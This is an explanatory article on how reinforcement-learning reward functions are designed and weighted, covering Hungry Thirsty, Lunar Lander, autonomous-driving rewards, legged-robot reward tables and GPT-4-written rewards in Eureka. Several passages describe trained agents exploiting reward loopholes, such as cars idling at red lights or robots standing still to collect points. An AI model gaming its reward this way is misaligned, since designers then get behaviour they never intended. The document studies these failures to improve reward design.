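These totals overstate the value of the trips because they leave out those where the agent gets thirsty before it reaches the food. That happens on 27 per cent of three-step walks and 61 per cent of nine-step walks. When those trips are included, P25's reward favours eating by only a tiny margin, even when the food is close.

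P23's reward passed the researchers' test when the food was nearby but failed when it was far away, as in the table. P23 had understood the problem and said that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would make the agent collect points at the water instead of looking for food. But the reward P23 submitted still gave 0.5 for that state.

The agent's behavior depends on the differences between the rewards, not on their signs. Under P25's reward, a step of eating earns 0.7 more than a step at the water, and a step of walking back thirsty earns 1.3 less. The agent therefore needs almost two steps of eating to make up for each step of the return journey. P25 never stated that ratio and probably didn't intend it. Lowering the 0.3 for drinking to 0 would not have fixed this, because the long trip would still earn less, at −0.35.

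A hand-chosen reward weight is not a reliable record of what its author valued. P25 knew the goal, had an incentive to reach it and still wrote a reward for something else. Booth and colleagues see this as support for inverse reward design, which treats a written reward as evidence about the designer's goal rather than an exact statement of it.

They acknowledge that they studied only one task, which had a known metric. Their method wouldn't apply to the many real problems where the metric is difficult to write down. Their definition of overfitting also ignores the order in which people try things. Someone who has tested a reward with one algorithm is more likely to adjust that algorithm's settings next than to switch to another, so the contexts people try are not a random sample. They recommend defining the reward twice, once as part of the task and once as a setting of the learning algorithm.

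### The reward in Lunar Lander

Lunar Lander, which Oleg Klimov created for Gym, is a larger test with a reward that many practitioners have used. A small spacecraft starts at the top of the screen with a random push and has to land between two flags. The source code, *lunar_lander.py*, first calculates a score for the craft's current state:

Φ = −100 × distance from the pad − 100 × speed − 100 × tilt + 10 × legs touching the ground

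Distance is in units of about half a screen, speed is in the simulator's own scaled units and tilt is in radians. On each step, the reward is

r = Φ(s′) − Φ(s) − 0.30 × main engine power − 0.03 × side engine power

where s is the state before the step and s′ the state after it. If the craft crashes or leaves the screen, the reward for the last step is −100 instead. If it comes to rest, the last reward is +100.

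The first part, Φ(s′) − Φ(s), is a difference of potentials, as in potential-based shaping, so the craft gains 10 points when a leg touches the ground and loses them if the leg lifts off again. A comment in the code describes this as the purpose of the leg bonus. If the craft earned 10 points on every step of contact, it could gain more by standing on one leg than by finishing.

But the reward departs from the safe form of shaping in two ways. One is that the hints don't cancel out by the end. Without discounting, they add up to Φ just before the last step minus Φ at the start, so the craft keeps whatever it has gained by getting close to the pad. According to Gymnasium's *Lunar Lander* page, the craft earns the final +100 for coming to rest "whether or not it is on the landing pad", so only the hints reward it for landing on the pad, which is the goal of the task.

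In the code, the craft starts about 1.4 units above the pad. An upright landing in the middle of the pad earns about 141 points for covering that distance, 20 for the legs and 100 for coming to rest. According to a comment in the code, a typical landing uses about 30 points of fuel, which leaves 231, plus some points for losing the initial speed. A score of 200 counts as a solution in Gymnasium. A landing half a unit to the side, on ground level with the pad, earns 50 points less. The main engine would have to run at full power for 167 steps, or more than three seconds, to use 50 points of fuel. If the hint were replaced with a properly safe one, the only advantage of landing on the pad would be to save fuel.

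The code also departs from the safe form by leaving out the discount factor. This omission adds (1 − γ)Φ(s′) to the reward at each step, or 0.01 × Φ(s′) when γ is 0.99. A craft hovering one unit from the pad has a Φ of −100, so it loses one point per step, more than three times the fuel penalty for running its main engine. This penalty for hovering comes from combining the reward with an algorithm's discount factor, so it doesn't appear in any line of the code.

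The documentation hasn't always described the reward clearly. In June 2026, Gymnasium's stable documentation still called the final 100 points an additional reward and described the leg bonus as if the craft earned it on every step. The development version from November 2026 states that the 100 points replace the last step's reward, but its description of the leg bonus is unchanged. According to the version history, version 1 added a leg bonus and "renormalized" the reward, and version 2 began counting energy, but the history gives no reasons for any of the weights. Fuel in the game is unlimited, so the fuel penalty reflects a preference for economy, or perhaps for a smoother flight.

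*MO-Lunar-Lander*, MO-Gymnasium's version for agents with several objectives, returns four separate rewards: the final landing or crash, the shaping, and the fuel used by each of the two types of engine. A researcher can weight these four openly. But the shaping reward still combines distance, speed, tilt and leg contact, so giving it a weight of zero would also remove the incentive to land on the pad.

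### Measuring agreement with a person's preferences

The studies of Hungry Thirsty suggest that people need a way to check a reward before they train an agent on it. The measure that *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* proposes for this is called the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person compares pairs of behaviours and states which is better. The reward function, with its discount factor, also ranks each pair, by return. The coefficient is a version of Kendall's tau:

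σ = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs on which the person's ranking and the reward's ranking agree, and Q is the number on which they disagree. X is the number of pairs tied only in the reward's ranking, and Y is the number tied only in the person's.

Knox's driving example has four prospects: a successful trip, staying parked, a crash, and a gamble with a 10 per cent risk of crashing. They form six pairs. A person who would rather stay parked than take the gamble ranks one pair differently from Knox's reward and the other five the same way, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

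Multiplying the reward by a positive number doesn't change the coefficient. Potential-based shaping doesn't either in tasks that run forever, if both behaviours in each pair start from the same distribution of states. The coefficient therefore tests the trade-offs in a reward, not how easily an algorithm can learn from it. The two equivalent rewards for Hungry Thirsty would get the same coefficient, although one produced much worse agents with a discount factor of 0.99. The coefficient can reveal a mistake like P25's, but not one that only makes learning harder.

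### Two studies with eleven people each

The 2025 paper tested the coefficient with 11 practitioners in Hungry Thirsty. Participants saw 12 example behaviours in order of preference, presented as an expert's ranking but actually produced from the task metric. They then chose between two reward functions, four times under each of three conditions. When they saw only the reward functions, they picked the one that trained better agents 65 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. This rose to 93 per cent when they also saw the coefficient for each reward function, and to 95 per cent when a diagram was added. Their average rating of mental workload, on a scale from 1 to 7, fell from 3.19 with the reward functions alone to 1.96 with the coefficient and 1.83 with both the coefficient and the diagram.

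One of the pairs, [−5, 0, 3.25, 5] and [−5, 1.5, 3.25, 5], differs only in the weight for being hungry but not thirsty, so comparing them isolates the effect of that weight. The researchers trained agents on both rewards with three algorithms and a range of settings. Raising the weight from 0 to 1.5 almost stopped the agents from eating. At the end of training, they averaged 31.6 steps without hunger per episode with the first reward and 1.2 with the second.

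In all 12 pairs, the better reward was the one with the lower number for that state. A participant who spotted this rule could have made every choice correctly without help, and three participants got perfect scores with the reward functions alone. The study therefore tested the coefficient mostly on one kind of mistake. The comparison also favoured the coefficient, because the expert's ranking and the correct answers came from the same task metric. A real expert's ranking could be inconsistent or incomplete, and producing it takes time that the study didn't count.

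In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) gave 11 practitioners, all with a master's degree or a doctorate, the harder task of setting eight reward weights for Lunar Lander from scratch. One of the researchers had compared 148 pairs of video clips, giving priority to landing on the pad, and participants saw 15 of these pairs. Whenever participants changed a weight, they saw the new return for both clips in each pair. Six participants, chosen at random, also saw the alignment coefficient.

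The researchers then trained agents on each participant's final weights and measured how often the craft landed with at least one leg on the pad. The average was 63 per cent for the six people who saw the coefficient and 20 per cent for the five who didn't. The group with the coefficient also reported a workload about 30 per cent lower. Participants changed the weights 44 times on average with the coefficient and 50 times without it.

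The standard error in the group without the coefficient was also 20 percentage points. With five people and scores between 0 and 100 per cent, this means one person's weights worked almost every time and the other four people's almost never did. If one more person had found good weights, the group's average would have been about 40 per cent. The reported p-value for the difference is 0.042, apparently from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.08.

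A sample of 11 can be enough to detect a large effect, especially when each person works under every condition, as in the 2025 study, but not to measure its size precisely. With only five or six people in a group, one unusually skilled participant can change the result. Both studies are more convincing as evidence that practitioners find it hard to predict what a set of weights will do. In the first, more than half of the participants did no better than chance when they had only the reward functions. In the second, four of five people with advanced degrees chose weights that almost never landed the craft on the pad, even though they could see exactly how their weights scored each pair of clips.

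With Klimov's original weights, the lander came down on the pad every time in the same test. Muslimani and colleagues also used a program to fit the eight weights to all 148 comparisons. Using a smoothed version of the coefficient, the program reached 70 per cent, about the same as the participants who had seen the coefficient.

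## Autonomous driving: what published reward weights imply about collisions

Researchers can check driving rewards, unlike the Ant's, against real-world data because governments publish how often human drivers crash. To make this comparison, Knox and colleagues closely studied 10 of the 19 driving publications they reviewed. They wrote to the authors for details missing from the papers, then calculated what each reward implies about collisions.

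### The reward in the CARLA paper

CARLA is an open-source simulator of city traffic. Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues (2017), in *CARLA*, introduced it and used it to compare a hand-designed driving system, a network that imitates recorded driving, and a reinforcement learning agent. At each step, the agent's reward was

r = 1000·Δd + 0.05·Δv − 0.00002·Δc − 2·Δs − 2·Δo

where Δ means the change since the previous step. Progress towards the goal, d, is in kilometres and speed, v, in kilometres per hour. The collision damage is c, and s and o are the shares of the car, from 0 to 1, that overlap the sidewalk and the opposite lane. (The printed formula subtracts the new d from the old one, which rewards progress only if d is the distance left, although the text calls it the distance travelled.)

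A thousand points per kilometre is one point per metre, so the other weights convert into metres of progress. Speeding up from a standstill to 60 km/h earns 3 points, or 3 metres. Moving fully onto the sidewalk loses 2 points, or 2 metres. Because the formula scores changes, the car regains those 2 points when it returns to the road, so a long drive along the sidewalk carries no net penalty if rewards are not discounted.

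The paper gives no unit for collision damage. Knox and colleagues assume that damage runs from 0 to 1, in which case the penalty for wrecking the car equals the reward for 0.02 millimetres of progress. If damage is instead a physical impulse, a 1,500-kilogram car that hits a wall at 60 km/h registers about 25,000 kilogram-metres per second and loses half a point, the reward for half a metre of progress. Even if the simulator measured impulse in kilogram-centimetres per second, the car would lose 50 points, the reward for 50 metres of progress.

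Most of the cost of a crash comes from a rule outside the formula. According to Knox and colleagues, a collision ended the episode, so a car that crashed halfway along a one-kilometre route lost the 500 points it could still have earned. (Dosovitskiy and colleagues write that collisions did not end episodes in their tests.)

On the hardest task, in the town and weather it had trained in, the agent completed 7 per cent of its trips, compared with 83 per cent for the network trained by imitation. The agent hit another car every 0.58 kilometres on average, but a pedestrian only every 17.8 kilometres. Dosovitskiy and colleagues suggest that a "large negative reward" for hitting pedestrians could explain why it hit them less often, but their formula has no separate term for pedestrians and no large weight on collisions.

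The reward may not have caused the crashes. Dosovitskiy and colleagues also say that an extensive search for good algorithm settings was not feasible. They didn't report the agent's return, so readers can't tell whether it failed to maximise the reward or maximised a reward that penalised crashes only lightly.

### A parked car and a crash halfway

Knox and colleagues compared a trip in which the car stays parked with one in which it drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Almost anyone would choose the parked car, but the crash has the higher return under seven of the nine rewards they could test. They could not test the reward from a tenth paper because collisions seem to be impossible in its task.

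The table gives their estimates, without discounting. Where a paper didn't give the length of the route, they usually assumed one kilometre.

| Task | Penalty for a crash | Crash halfway | Parked | Successful trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City driving, CARLA paper | 0.00002 × damage | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| City driving, trained partly by imitation | 100 | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
| City driving with a motion planner | 50 | 175 | −3,711 | 550 |
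| City driving with traffic lights | 1 | 599 | 25 | 1,200 |
| Roundabout | 10 | 602 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Highway | 10 | 674 | 0 | 1,358 |
| Racing game | none | 532,980 | 0 | 1,065,960 |
| Crossing an intersection | 10 | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Driving through a crowd | 1,000 × (speed² + 0.5) | −2,342 | −120 | −31 |

Knox and colleagues report a value of −516 for the crash in the crowd. This figure leaves out the speed term, and their later results match −2,342 instead. They also note that the racing game should not be judged by the standards of real roads.

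A penalty of 10 puts the parked car ahead at the intersection but not at the roundabout. The car earns only one point for arriving at the intersection, whereas at the roundabout it earns up to 5 points every tenth of a second, so a crash cancels out a fifth of a second of driving at that maximum rate. In the second row, the car earns 60 points per step at 60 km/h and recovers the penalty of 100 in a sixth of a second. *Interpretable End-to-end Urban Autonomous Driving with Latent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses a collision weight of 200, which equals what its car earns in 25 steps at the target speed of 8 metres per second.

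A successful trip has the highest return in every row, so none of these rewards would make a skilled driver aim for a wall. The order of the other two outcomes matters when the car might not arrive. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) describes a car that is stuck behind an obstacle and loses points for every moment it waits, until hitting the obstacle would lose fewer points than waiting longer. With the roundabout reward, the car loses one point for each second it waits and a single 10 points if it crashes. If the obstacle is never going to move and more than ten seconds remain, the car gets a higher return by driving into it.

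### Indifference points

The intersection and crowd rewards pass this test, but passing shows only that they rank a guaranteed crash below staying parked. Real drivers accept some risk, so Knox and colleagues also calculated how much risk each reward allows. They used the continuity condition behind the reward hypothesis, under which some gamble between a successful trip and a crash is exactly as good as staying parked.

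Suppose a successful trip is worth 100, staying parked 0 and a crash −10. If p is the chance of success at which driving and parking have the same expected return, then

0 = 100p − 10(1 − p)

so p = 1/11 and p/(1 − p) = 0.1, or one successful trip for every ten crashes. On a 10-kilometre route with crashes at the halfway point, those eleven trips cover 10 + 10 × 5 = 60 kilometres and include ten crashes. A car that crashes every 6 kilometres is therefore as good as a parked one under this reward, and a car that crashes every 7 kilometres is better. The general formula is

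kilometres per crash = (p/(1 − p) + 0.5) × route length

The result is one crash every 0.11 kilometres for the intersection reward and one every 1.02 kilometres for the crowd reward, the lowest rate of the nine.

For comparison, Knox and colleagues took the crash rate of American drivers aged 16 and 17, the most crash-prone age group in their data, and multiplied it by 37 to estimate the rate for a legally drunk driver of that age. By that estimate, the drunk teenager crashes roughly every 2,000 kilometres. None of the nine rewards required safer driving than this, and the crowd reward allowed about 2,000 times as many crashes per kilometre.

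The comparison is somewhat biased against the crowd reward. The human figures count only crashes reported to the police, and the simulated car was moving at 1.35 metres per second, about walking pace. The reward's crash penalty grows with the square of the speed, so for a crash at 50 km/h the same calculation gives one crash every 87 kilometres, which is still more than 20 times the drunk teenager's rate.

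The result also depends on how long the car stays parked. Knox and colleagues counted only the first 120 seconds, but the car loses a point for every second it waits. After about 39 minutes, its return would be lower than that of a car that had crashed.

### The penalty that human-level safety would need

The formula can also be solved for the crash penalty. On a 10-kilometre route where success is worth 100 and parking 0, a policy that crashes once every D kilometres scores the same as parking if the penalty is 100 × (D/10 − 0.5). The human crash rates in the last two rows below come from *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025).

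| Crash rate | Kilometres per crash | Crash penalty |
|---|---|---|
| The example above | 6 | 10 |
| Drunk driver aged 16 or 17 | about 2,000 | about 20,000 |
| Human drivers in San Francisco | 24,800 | about 248,000 |
| US drivers, crashes reported to police | 829,000 | about 8.3 million |

The last two penalties differ by a factor of 33, so a designer who wants "human-level" safety still has to decide which drivers, roads and crashes to count. The penalty also depends on route length. If the designer keeps the reward of 100 for success but shortens the route to one kilometre, the same safety standard requires a penalty ten times as large.

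The CARLA reward gives about one point per metre, so the collision penalty would have to be roughly the number of metres driven per crash at whatever crash rate is considered acceptable. That is about 25 million points for the San Francisco rate and 830 million for the national rate.

Knox and colleagues suggest measuring every outcome in money, so that a designer can add them up without inventing weights. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020, a figure for comparing small changes in the risk of death with financial costs. If a trip is worth $20 to a passenger, one death offsets the value of 580,000 trips. The department's figure is still a value judgment, but a public body made it openly and applies it elsewhere.

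### The case for small penalties

Designers have a practical reason to keep crash penalties low. An agent crashes often early in training, and if the penalty is large enough, it learns not to move.

Under the example reward, a penalty of 10 makes driving better than parking even for an agent early in training that crashes on nine trips out of ten. If the penalty is 8.3 million, driving is worthwhile only if the agent crashes on fewer than one trip in 83,000. No agent can drive that safely early in training, so it does better by staying parked, which gives it no practice to improve from.

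Knox and colleagues reply that this is a problem for the learning method, not a reason to change the definition of good driving. The largest collision penalty at which an agent will still drive also depends on how well it drives. An agent that crashes on half its trips stops driving if the penalty exceeds 100, but one that crashes on 1 per cent of them keeps driving at penalties of up to 9,900. A fixed penalty low enough to keep an unskilled agent driving is therefore far too low once the agent has improved.

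Knox and colleagues propose fixing the true collision penalty first, at a level that reflects an acceptable risk, then starting training with a smaller penalty and raising it to the true value as the agent improves. Alternatively, a designer could start with a policy that already drives fairly well. They didn't test either idea, and they list a demonstration as future work. A demonstration might be difficult because an agent that rarely crashes has few crashes to learn from, and a penalty in the millions could cause the numerical problems that led DeepMind to clip Atari scores.

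### How the authors chose and reported their weights

Knox and colleagues studied ten papers closely and learned from eight of the research teams how they had designed their rewards. All eight teams had started with a weighted sum and changed the weights or terms by trial and error until the agent drove satisfactorily. Booth's experiments with Hungry Thirsty show how trial-and-error design can go wrong.

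Only one of the ten papers gave the full reward, the discount factor, the rules for ending an episode and the length of a time step. For the CARLA paper, Knox and colleagues had to take the time step from other work that used the simulator, and the paper's first author could only say that the discount factor was probably 0.99.

The shaping in most of the 19 publications included bonuses for overtaking and penalties for changing lanes or turning the wheel. A penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian. In a milder case, the racing agent's designers acknowledged that their car took poor lines through corners partly because its reward favoured the centre of the track.

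Knox and colleagues turned these problems into eight checks. A reward that fails any of the first four has a fault, while failing one of the others is a warning:

1. Unsafe shaping: the reward includes hints about how to drive, with no guarantee that they leave the best policy unchanged.
2. Wrong order: people agree that one trip is better than another, but the reward ranks them the other way round.
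3. Wrong risk: the indifference point allows more or less risk than people would accept.
4. Loopholes: trained agents do something undesirable that the reward encourages.
5. Missing outcomes: the reward leaves out something people care about.
6. Redundant outcomes: two terms count the same thing, such as a collision penalty and a repair bill.
7. Trial and error: the designer tuned the reward to make agents perform better.
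8. Incomplete description: the paper leaves out part of the reward or the task.

In their review, Abouelazm and colleagues found many of the same faults. Many rewards subtract the same amount for a low-speed scrape as for hitting a pedestrian at high speed, and nine of the publications ignore comfort. They also looked for an industry standard that defines safety in a form a reward designer could use, and found none.

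### Fewer terms and more data

Some designers have responded by removing most of the weights. *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) starts from Roach, a popular CARLA agent whose reward adds up terms for speed, position and heading. Hand-written rules calculate the ideal value of each. The agent earned the full speed reward for standing still at a red light, so it sometimes learned to stay there when the light turned green and wait for the next red.

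Their own reward has one main term:

r = RC × p₁ × p₂ × … − T

RC is the percentage of the route the car completes on that step, and it sums to 100 over the whole route. Each p is a factor between 0 and 1 that reduces this reward while the car breaks a soft rule, such as the speed limit. A collision ends the episode. T is 1 for a collision or a red-light violation and 0 for everything else. Jaeger and colleagues kept it small so that it wouldn't deter an untrained agent from driving.

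This reward also fails the parked-car test, because a car that crashes halfway earns 50 − 1 = 49 points, while a parked car earns none. Crashing instead of finishing loses the car 51 points at the halfway mark, but 2 when 1 per cent of the route is left.

Jaeger and colleagues instead require the behaviour that maximises the reward to also maximise the benchmark score. Their reward meets this standard because completing a route without infractions maximises both. But the standard doesn't determine how to rank drivers that make mistakes, as every driver so far does. CARLA's official driving score has the same weakness. It multiplies route completion by a factor that falls with each infraction, so a car that crashes halfway and stops there still scores higher than one that never sets off.

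Jaeger and colleagues compared the two rewards by training agents with PPO, which updates its network on one batch of experience at a time. The table gives the average driving scores, out of 100, for two batch sizes.

| Reward | Batches of 256 | Batches of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Roach | 34 | 2 |
| CaRL | 21 | 38 |

Roach's reward was better with small batches. With large ones it was nearly useless, because the agent learned to stand still on many routes and collect the points for position and heading. With each reward at its better batch size, CaRL scored 38 and Roach 34. The difference is small given that the standard deviation between training runs was 3 for CaRL and 7 for Roach.

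The simple reward's main advantage is that it works with large batches, which allow training on much more data. With 30 times as much data, CaRL's score rose to 64, and it collided with other vehicles at about a seventh of the rate of Roach with Roach's original settings. A reward that fails the parked-car test can therefore produce a much safer driver than earlier rewards did, at least in a simulator.

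The reward still contains hand-set numbers. A car that is 4 km/h over the limit earns half the usual reward for each metre, and at 8 km/h over it earns nothing. If a simple forecast predicts a collision within a second, the reward is halved for the next 500 steps. The formula does not favour arriving sooner. Jaeger and colleagues leave that to the discount factor, a setting of the learning algorithm that therefore determines how much the car hurries.

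In nuPlan, a simulator based on recorded traffic, each scene lasts 15 seconds. A car that had finished its route lost no reward by crashing, and the agents drove aggressively, so Jaeger and colleagues had to add a survival bonus worth 60 of the 100 points. A parked car now earns 60 points and one that crashes halfway earns about 50, so the reward passes the parked-car test, although that wasn't the purpose of the bonus. The indifference point between parking and driving is still about four crashes for each successful trip.

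NuPlan's official score weights progress, time to collision, speed-limit compliance and comfort in the ratio 5:5:4:2, then multiplies the result by factors for collisions and other serious failures. Jaeger and colleagues trained a second agent on a reward with the same ratio, and the score in recorded traffic rose from 91.3 to 93.9. They also doubled the training data, so the new weights may not explain the whole gain. They don't recommend this reward for general use, because a parked car gets full marks for everything except progress, and those other terms make up 11/16 of the total weight. In CARLA, where cars start from rest, a reward of this kind made the agents worse.

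### One policy for many weights

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues at Apple kept the weights but varied them between agents. Their simulator, GIGAFLOW, puts up to 150 vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians on its roads, all controlled by copies of the same network. The reward includes terms for reaching the goal, avoiding collisions and keeping to the lane, and penalties for running red lights and stop signs and for harsh acceleration. Each agent gets its own random weights for these terms, and the network receives them as an input.

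The network therefore learns a range of driving styles. During training, some agents drive cautiously, others tend to run red lights, and a few drive against traffic. An agent can't see the other agents' weights, so it has to cope with all of these styles. After training, a user can change the car's style by changing the weights given as input. Lowering the weight on red lights, for example, makes the car more likely to run them.

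This makes it much easier to find out what a weight does, because the researcher can change it and run another test drive, without the retraining that an ordinary agent would need. The method is also a practical version of an approach that Knox and colleagues discuss, in which designers wait until after training to choose the weights, though someone still has to choose them before the car drives.

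GIGAFLOW's policy beat the best previous results on the CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax benchmarks without training on any of them, even though they define good driving differently. CARLA penalises running a red light nearly as heavily as hitting another vehicle. NuPlan does not penalise running red lights but does penalise hard braking, so a driver can score higher by running a light than by braking hard to stop for it.

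For a longer test, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues gave all the simulated drivers weights that put safety first. The cars then averaged more than 3 million kilometres between incidents, compared with 829,000 kilometres between police-reported crashes for American drivers. The comparison is limited because every other road user in the simulation was an equally cautious copy of the same network. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues write that nobody can make claims about real roads until the policy has been transferred to them.

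Jaeger and colleagues object that users of GIGAFLOW must tune the weights after training to get a good driver, and that learning many driving styles may take more data. GIGAFLOW needed a trillion samples to reach 93.8 on nuPlan with reactive traffic, while the tuned version of CaRL reached 93.1 with a billion. Total compute was similar, however, because GIGAFLOW's simulator is much faster.

A later attempt to build on GIGAFLOW had mixed results. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes policies trained on a map of Tartu, Estonia, where the researchers eventually want to deploy them. Varying the reward weights produced the intended range of driving styles, and the cars negotiated the test intersections without collisions. But the policies did worse than GIGAFLOW on CARLA and Waymax. They ignored stop signs, exploited a reward loophole at traffic-light stop lines,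 and relied too much on other cars to give way. The researchers name reward design as one of the main remaining problems, along with scale and the limits on what a car can see.

Relying on others to give way is a particular risk for agents that have driven only among copies of themselves. *SPACeR* (2025) warns that policies trained only to maximise reward may behave unpredictably around people, and adds a reward for driving as a model of human drivers would. The designer then has to decide how much weight to give human-like driving relative to arriving quickly or avoiding a crash.

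*Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) reports tests with small amounts of recorded human driving. For agents trained on 100 maps, 30 minutes of recordings cut the rate of at-fault collisions from 29 to 17 per cent in traffic controlled by a standard driver model, while three hours cut it only to 22 per cent. Agents trained on 50,000 maps without recordings had a rate of 3.8 per cent, so in these tests a wider variety of roads reduced collisions more than human examples did.

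## Simulated robots: inherited reward tables and rewards written by language models

The driving agents stayed in simulators, but researchers regularly run walking policies on real robots. Many of these policies are trained with rewards that resemble one table from 2021. In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021) trained thousands of simulated copies of ANYmal, a four-legged robot, at once on a single graphics processor. The robots learned to cross stairs and rough ground in under 20 minutes, while comparable methods had needed more than 80 hours. The policy also worked on the physical robot. The group released its code as legged_gym.

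### Nine terms for a walking robot

ANYmal's task is to follow commands for speed and turning rate. Its reward has nine terms:

| Term | Quantity | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Speed tracking | exp(−e²/0.25), where e is the error in horizontal speed | 1 |
| Turn tracking | the same curve for the error in turning rate | 0.5 |
| Vertical speed | squared speed up or down | −4 |
| Roll and pitch | squared speed of rotation | −0.05 |
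| Joint motion | squared joint accelerations plus squared joint speeds | −0.001 |
| Joint torques | squared torques | −0.00002 |
| Action rate | squared rate of change of the joints' target positions | −0.25 |
| Collisions | number of knee, shin and similar contacts | −0.001 |
| Air time | each foot's time in the air, minus 0.5 seconds | 2 |

Rudin and colleagues also multiply every weight by the length of a time step, 0.02 seconds, which doesn't change the trade-offs.

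The penalties on vertical speed and on roll and pitch discourage bouncing and rocking. The penalties on torques, accelerations, changes of target and collisions are meant to make the motion smoother and more natural. The air-time term favours long steps. A foot that lands after 0.3 seconds in the air lowers the reward, and one that lands after 0.7 seconds raises it. Rudin and colleagues included this term out of an aesthetic preference for longer steps.

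For small errors, the speed-tracking curve is close to 1 − 4e². With a weight of 4 on vertical speed, moving up or down at 0.1 metres per second therefore loses about 0.04 points, about the same as missing the commanded speed by that amount. At 1 metre per second, vertical motion loses 4 points, while a tracking error of the same size loses 0.98, and no tracking error can lose more than 1.

The robot always learned to trot, but it often dragged a leg or held its body unreasonably high or low until Rudin and colleagues tuned the reward weights. They don't report which weights they changed or how many versions they tried.

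### What later researchers copied

The weights in the code differ from those in the paper. Context7's *legged gym*, a copy of the project's documentation, gives an example configuration with weights of 2 for vertical speed, 0.00001 for torques and 1 for air time, each half the value in the paper. Its collision weight is 1, a thousand times the paper's. The example is for a generic robot, so it doesn't establish which weights were used to train ANYmal.

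The printed weight for joint motion is also hard to believe. If 12 joints each accelerate at 50 radians per second squared, a weight of 0.001 subtracts 30 points, 20 times the maximum tracking reward. MotrixLab's *Unitree GO1 Locomotion*, which otherwise keeps most of legged_gym's numbers, weights acceleration at 2.5·10⁻⁷, which subtracts 0.0075 for the same motion. As with rllab's robots, the code is probably more reliable than the paper.

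The weight of 0.05 on roll and pitch is the inherited value that later papers most often keep. It appears in four papers with different aims: *Bridging the Gap* (2026), which trains robots with soft actor-critic instead of PPO; *SafeExplorer* (2026), on learning with recovery interventions; *LocoWM* (2026), on a robot with both legs and wheels; and *PROOF* (2026), on a fallback for unfamiliar conditions. The last column of the table gives the penalty for a small vertical speed relative to the reward lost to an equal error in following the commanded speed.

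| Source | Speed tracking | Vertical speed | Roll and pitch | Vertical speed relative to speed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rudin and colleagues | 1 | −4 | −0.05 | 1 |
| Context7 | 1 | −2 | −0.05 | 1/2 |
| *Bridging the Gap* | 1.5 | −2 | −0.05 | 1/3 |
| *SafeExplorer* | 4 | −2 | −0.05 | 1/8 |
| *LocoWM*, second stage | 1 | −10 | −0.05 | 2.5 |
| *PROOF* | 1.5 | −1 | −0.05 | 1/6 |

A copied weight can produce a different trade-off if the other weights change. *SafeExplorer* has the same −2 weight for vertical speed as legged_gym's example, but its tracking weight is four times as large, so bouncing counts a quarter as much relative to tracking.

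Some changes have an obvious purpose. *UniLab* (2026) sets the Unitree Go1's vertical-speed penalty at five times the tracking weight on flat ground, but at two thirds of the tracking weight on rough ground, where the robot has to move up and down. The torque weight should depend on the robot's size. A robot a quarter as heavy as ANYmal needs at most about a quarter of the torque to stand, so its squared torque is a sixteenth or less. To keep the penalty the same, the weight would have to rise at least sixteenfold. But Rudin and colleagues lowered it when they moved to such a robot, the Unitree A1. *Bridging the Gap* and *SafeExplorer* use 0.0002 for robots of about that size, ten times the 2021 figure.

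Two-legged robots needed larger changes. Rudin and colleagues had to add a reward for standing on one foot to get the robot Cassie to walk. The code in Modulabs' *H1 RewardsCfg 설정* shows that Isaac Lab, a widely used robot-training library from NVIDIA, does not penalize the humanoid H1 for vertical speed but deducts 200 points, before any scaling, when a failure ends the episode. *Bridging the Gap* uses the same −200 for another humanoid, the G1.

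Even a library's example rewards can fail on a new robot. *A Gait Driven Reinforcement Learning Framework for Humanoid Robots* (2025) describes a humanoid that kept its balance but stood still when told to walk at 0.625 metres per second. With the usual tracking curve, standing still at that command earns 21 per cent of the speed reward and avoids most of the penalties for moving. The robot walked once the researchers added reward terms for a regular gait. In *[Question] How to tune feet_air_time weight for reward*, a user whose small quadruped walked without lifting its feet complained that the weights in papers based on legged_gym "do not transfer".

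Another inherited feature is a floor that keeps the total reward from going below zero. LeggedGym-Ex's *legged robot config*, from a project derived from legged_gym, applies this floor by default. *MuJoCo Playground* (Zakka, Tabanpour and colleagues, 2025) also applies it in its collection of robot tasks. The floor partly serves the same purpose as the Ant's survival bonus, because a robot that can't lose points on any step gains nothing by ending the episode early. But once the penalties exceed the tracking reward, further penalties have no effect. A robot that earns 1.5 for tracking gets 0 whether its penalties total 2 or 20, so reducing them from 20 to 2 earns it nothing.

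Zakka and colleagues print the formulas for their reward terms but not the weights, which readers have to find in the code. They also write that reward design is hard to automate, because what a robot ought to do is "an expression of human preference".

### How Eureka writes a reward

Earlier programs for automatic reward search mostly adjusted numbers inside a template that a person had written. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, let a language model, GPT-4, write the whole function. Their method has five steps:

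1. GPT-4 receives a description of the task and the simulator's source code, without the reward.
2. It writes 16 reward functions, including the weights.
3. PPO trains a robot with each function that runs.
4. The task metric, which comes with the benchmark, scores each trained robot.
5. GPT-4 receives the best function, with the task metric and the value of each reward term at several points in training, and writes 16 new versions.

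Each search had five rounds, and Ma and colleagues ran five searches per task, so up to 400 reward functions competed for each task.

One of the printed examples, for a robot hand that turns an object, shows why the weights are hard to read as judgments. GPT-4 gave weights of 0.5 to the object's rotation, 0.3 to the fingers' distance from it and −0.2 to an "angular velocity penalty". Despite its name, this penalty shrinks as the object spins faster above a speed of 0.5, where its formula is exp(−5 × (speed − 0.5)). Before weighting, the penalty is 0.61 at a speed of 0.6 and only 0.007 at 1.5.

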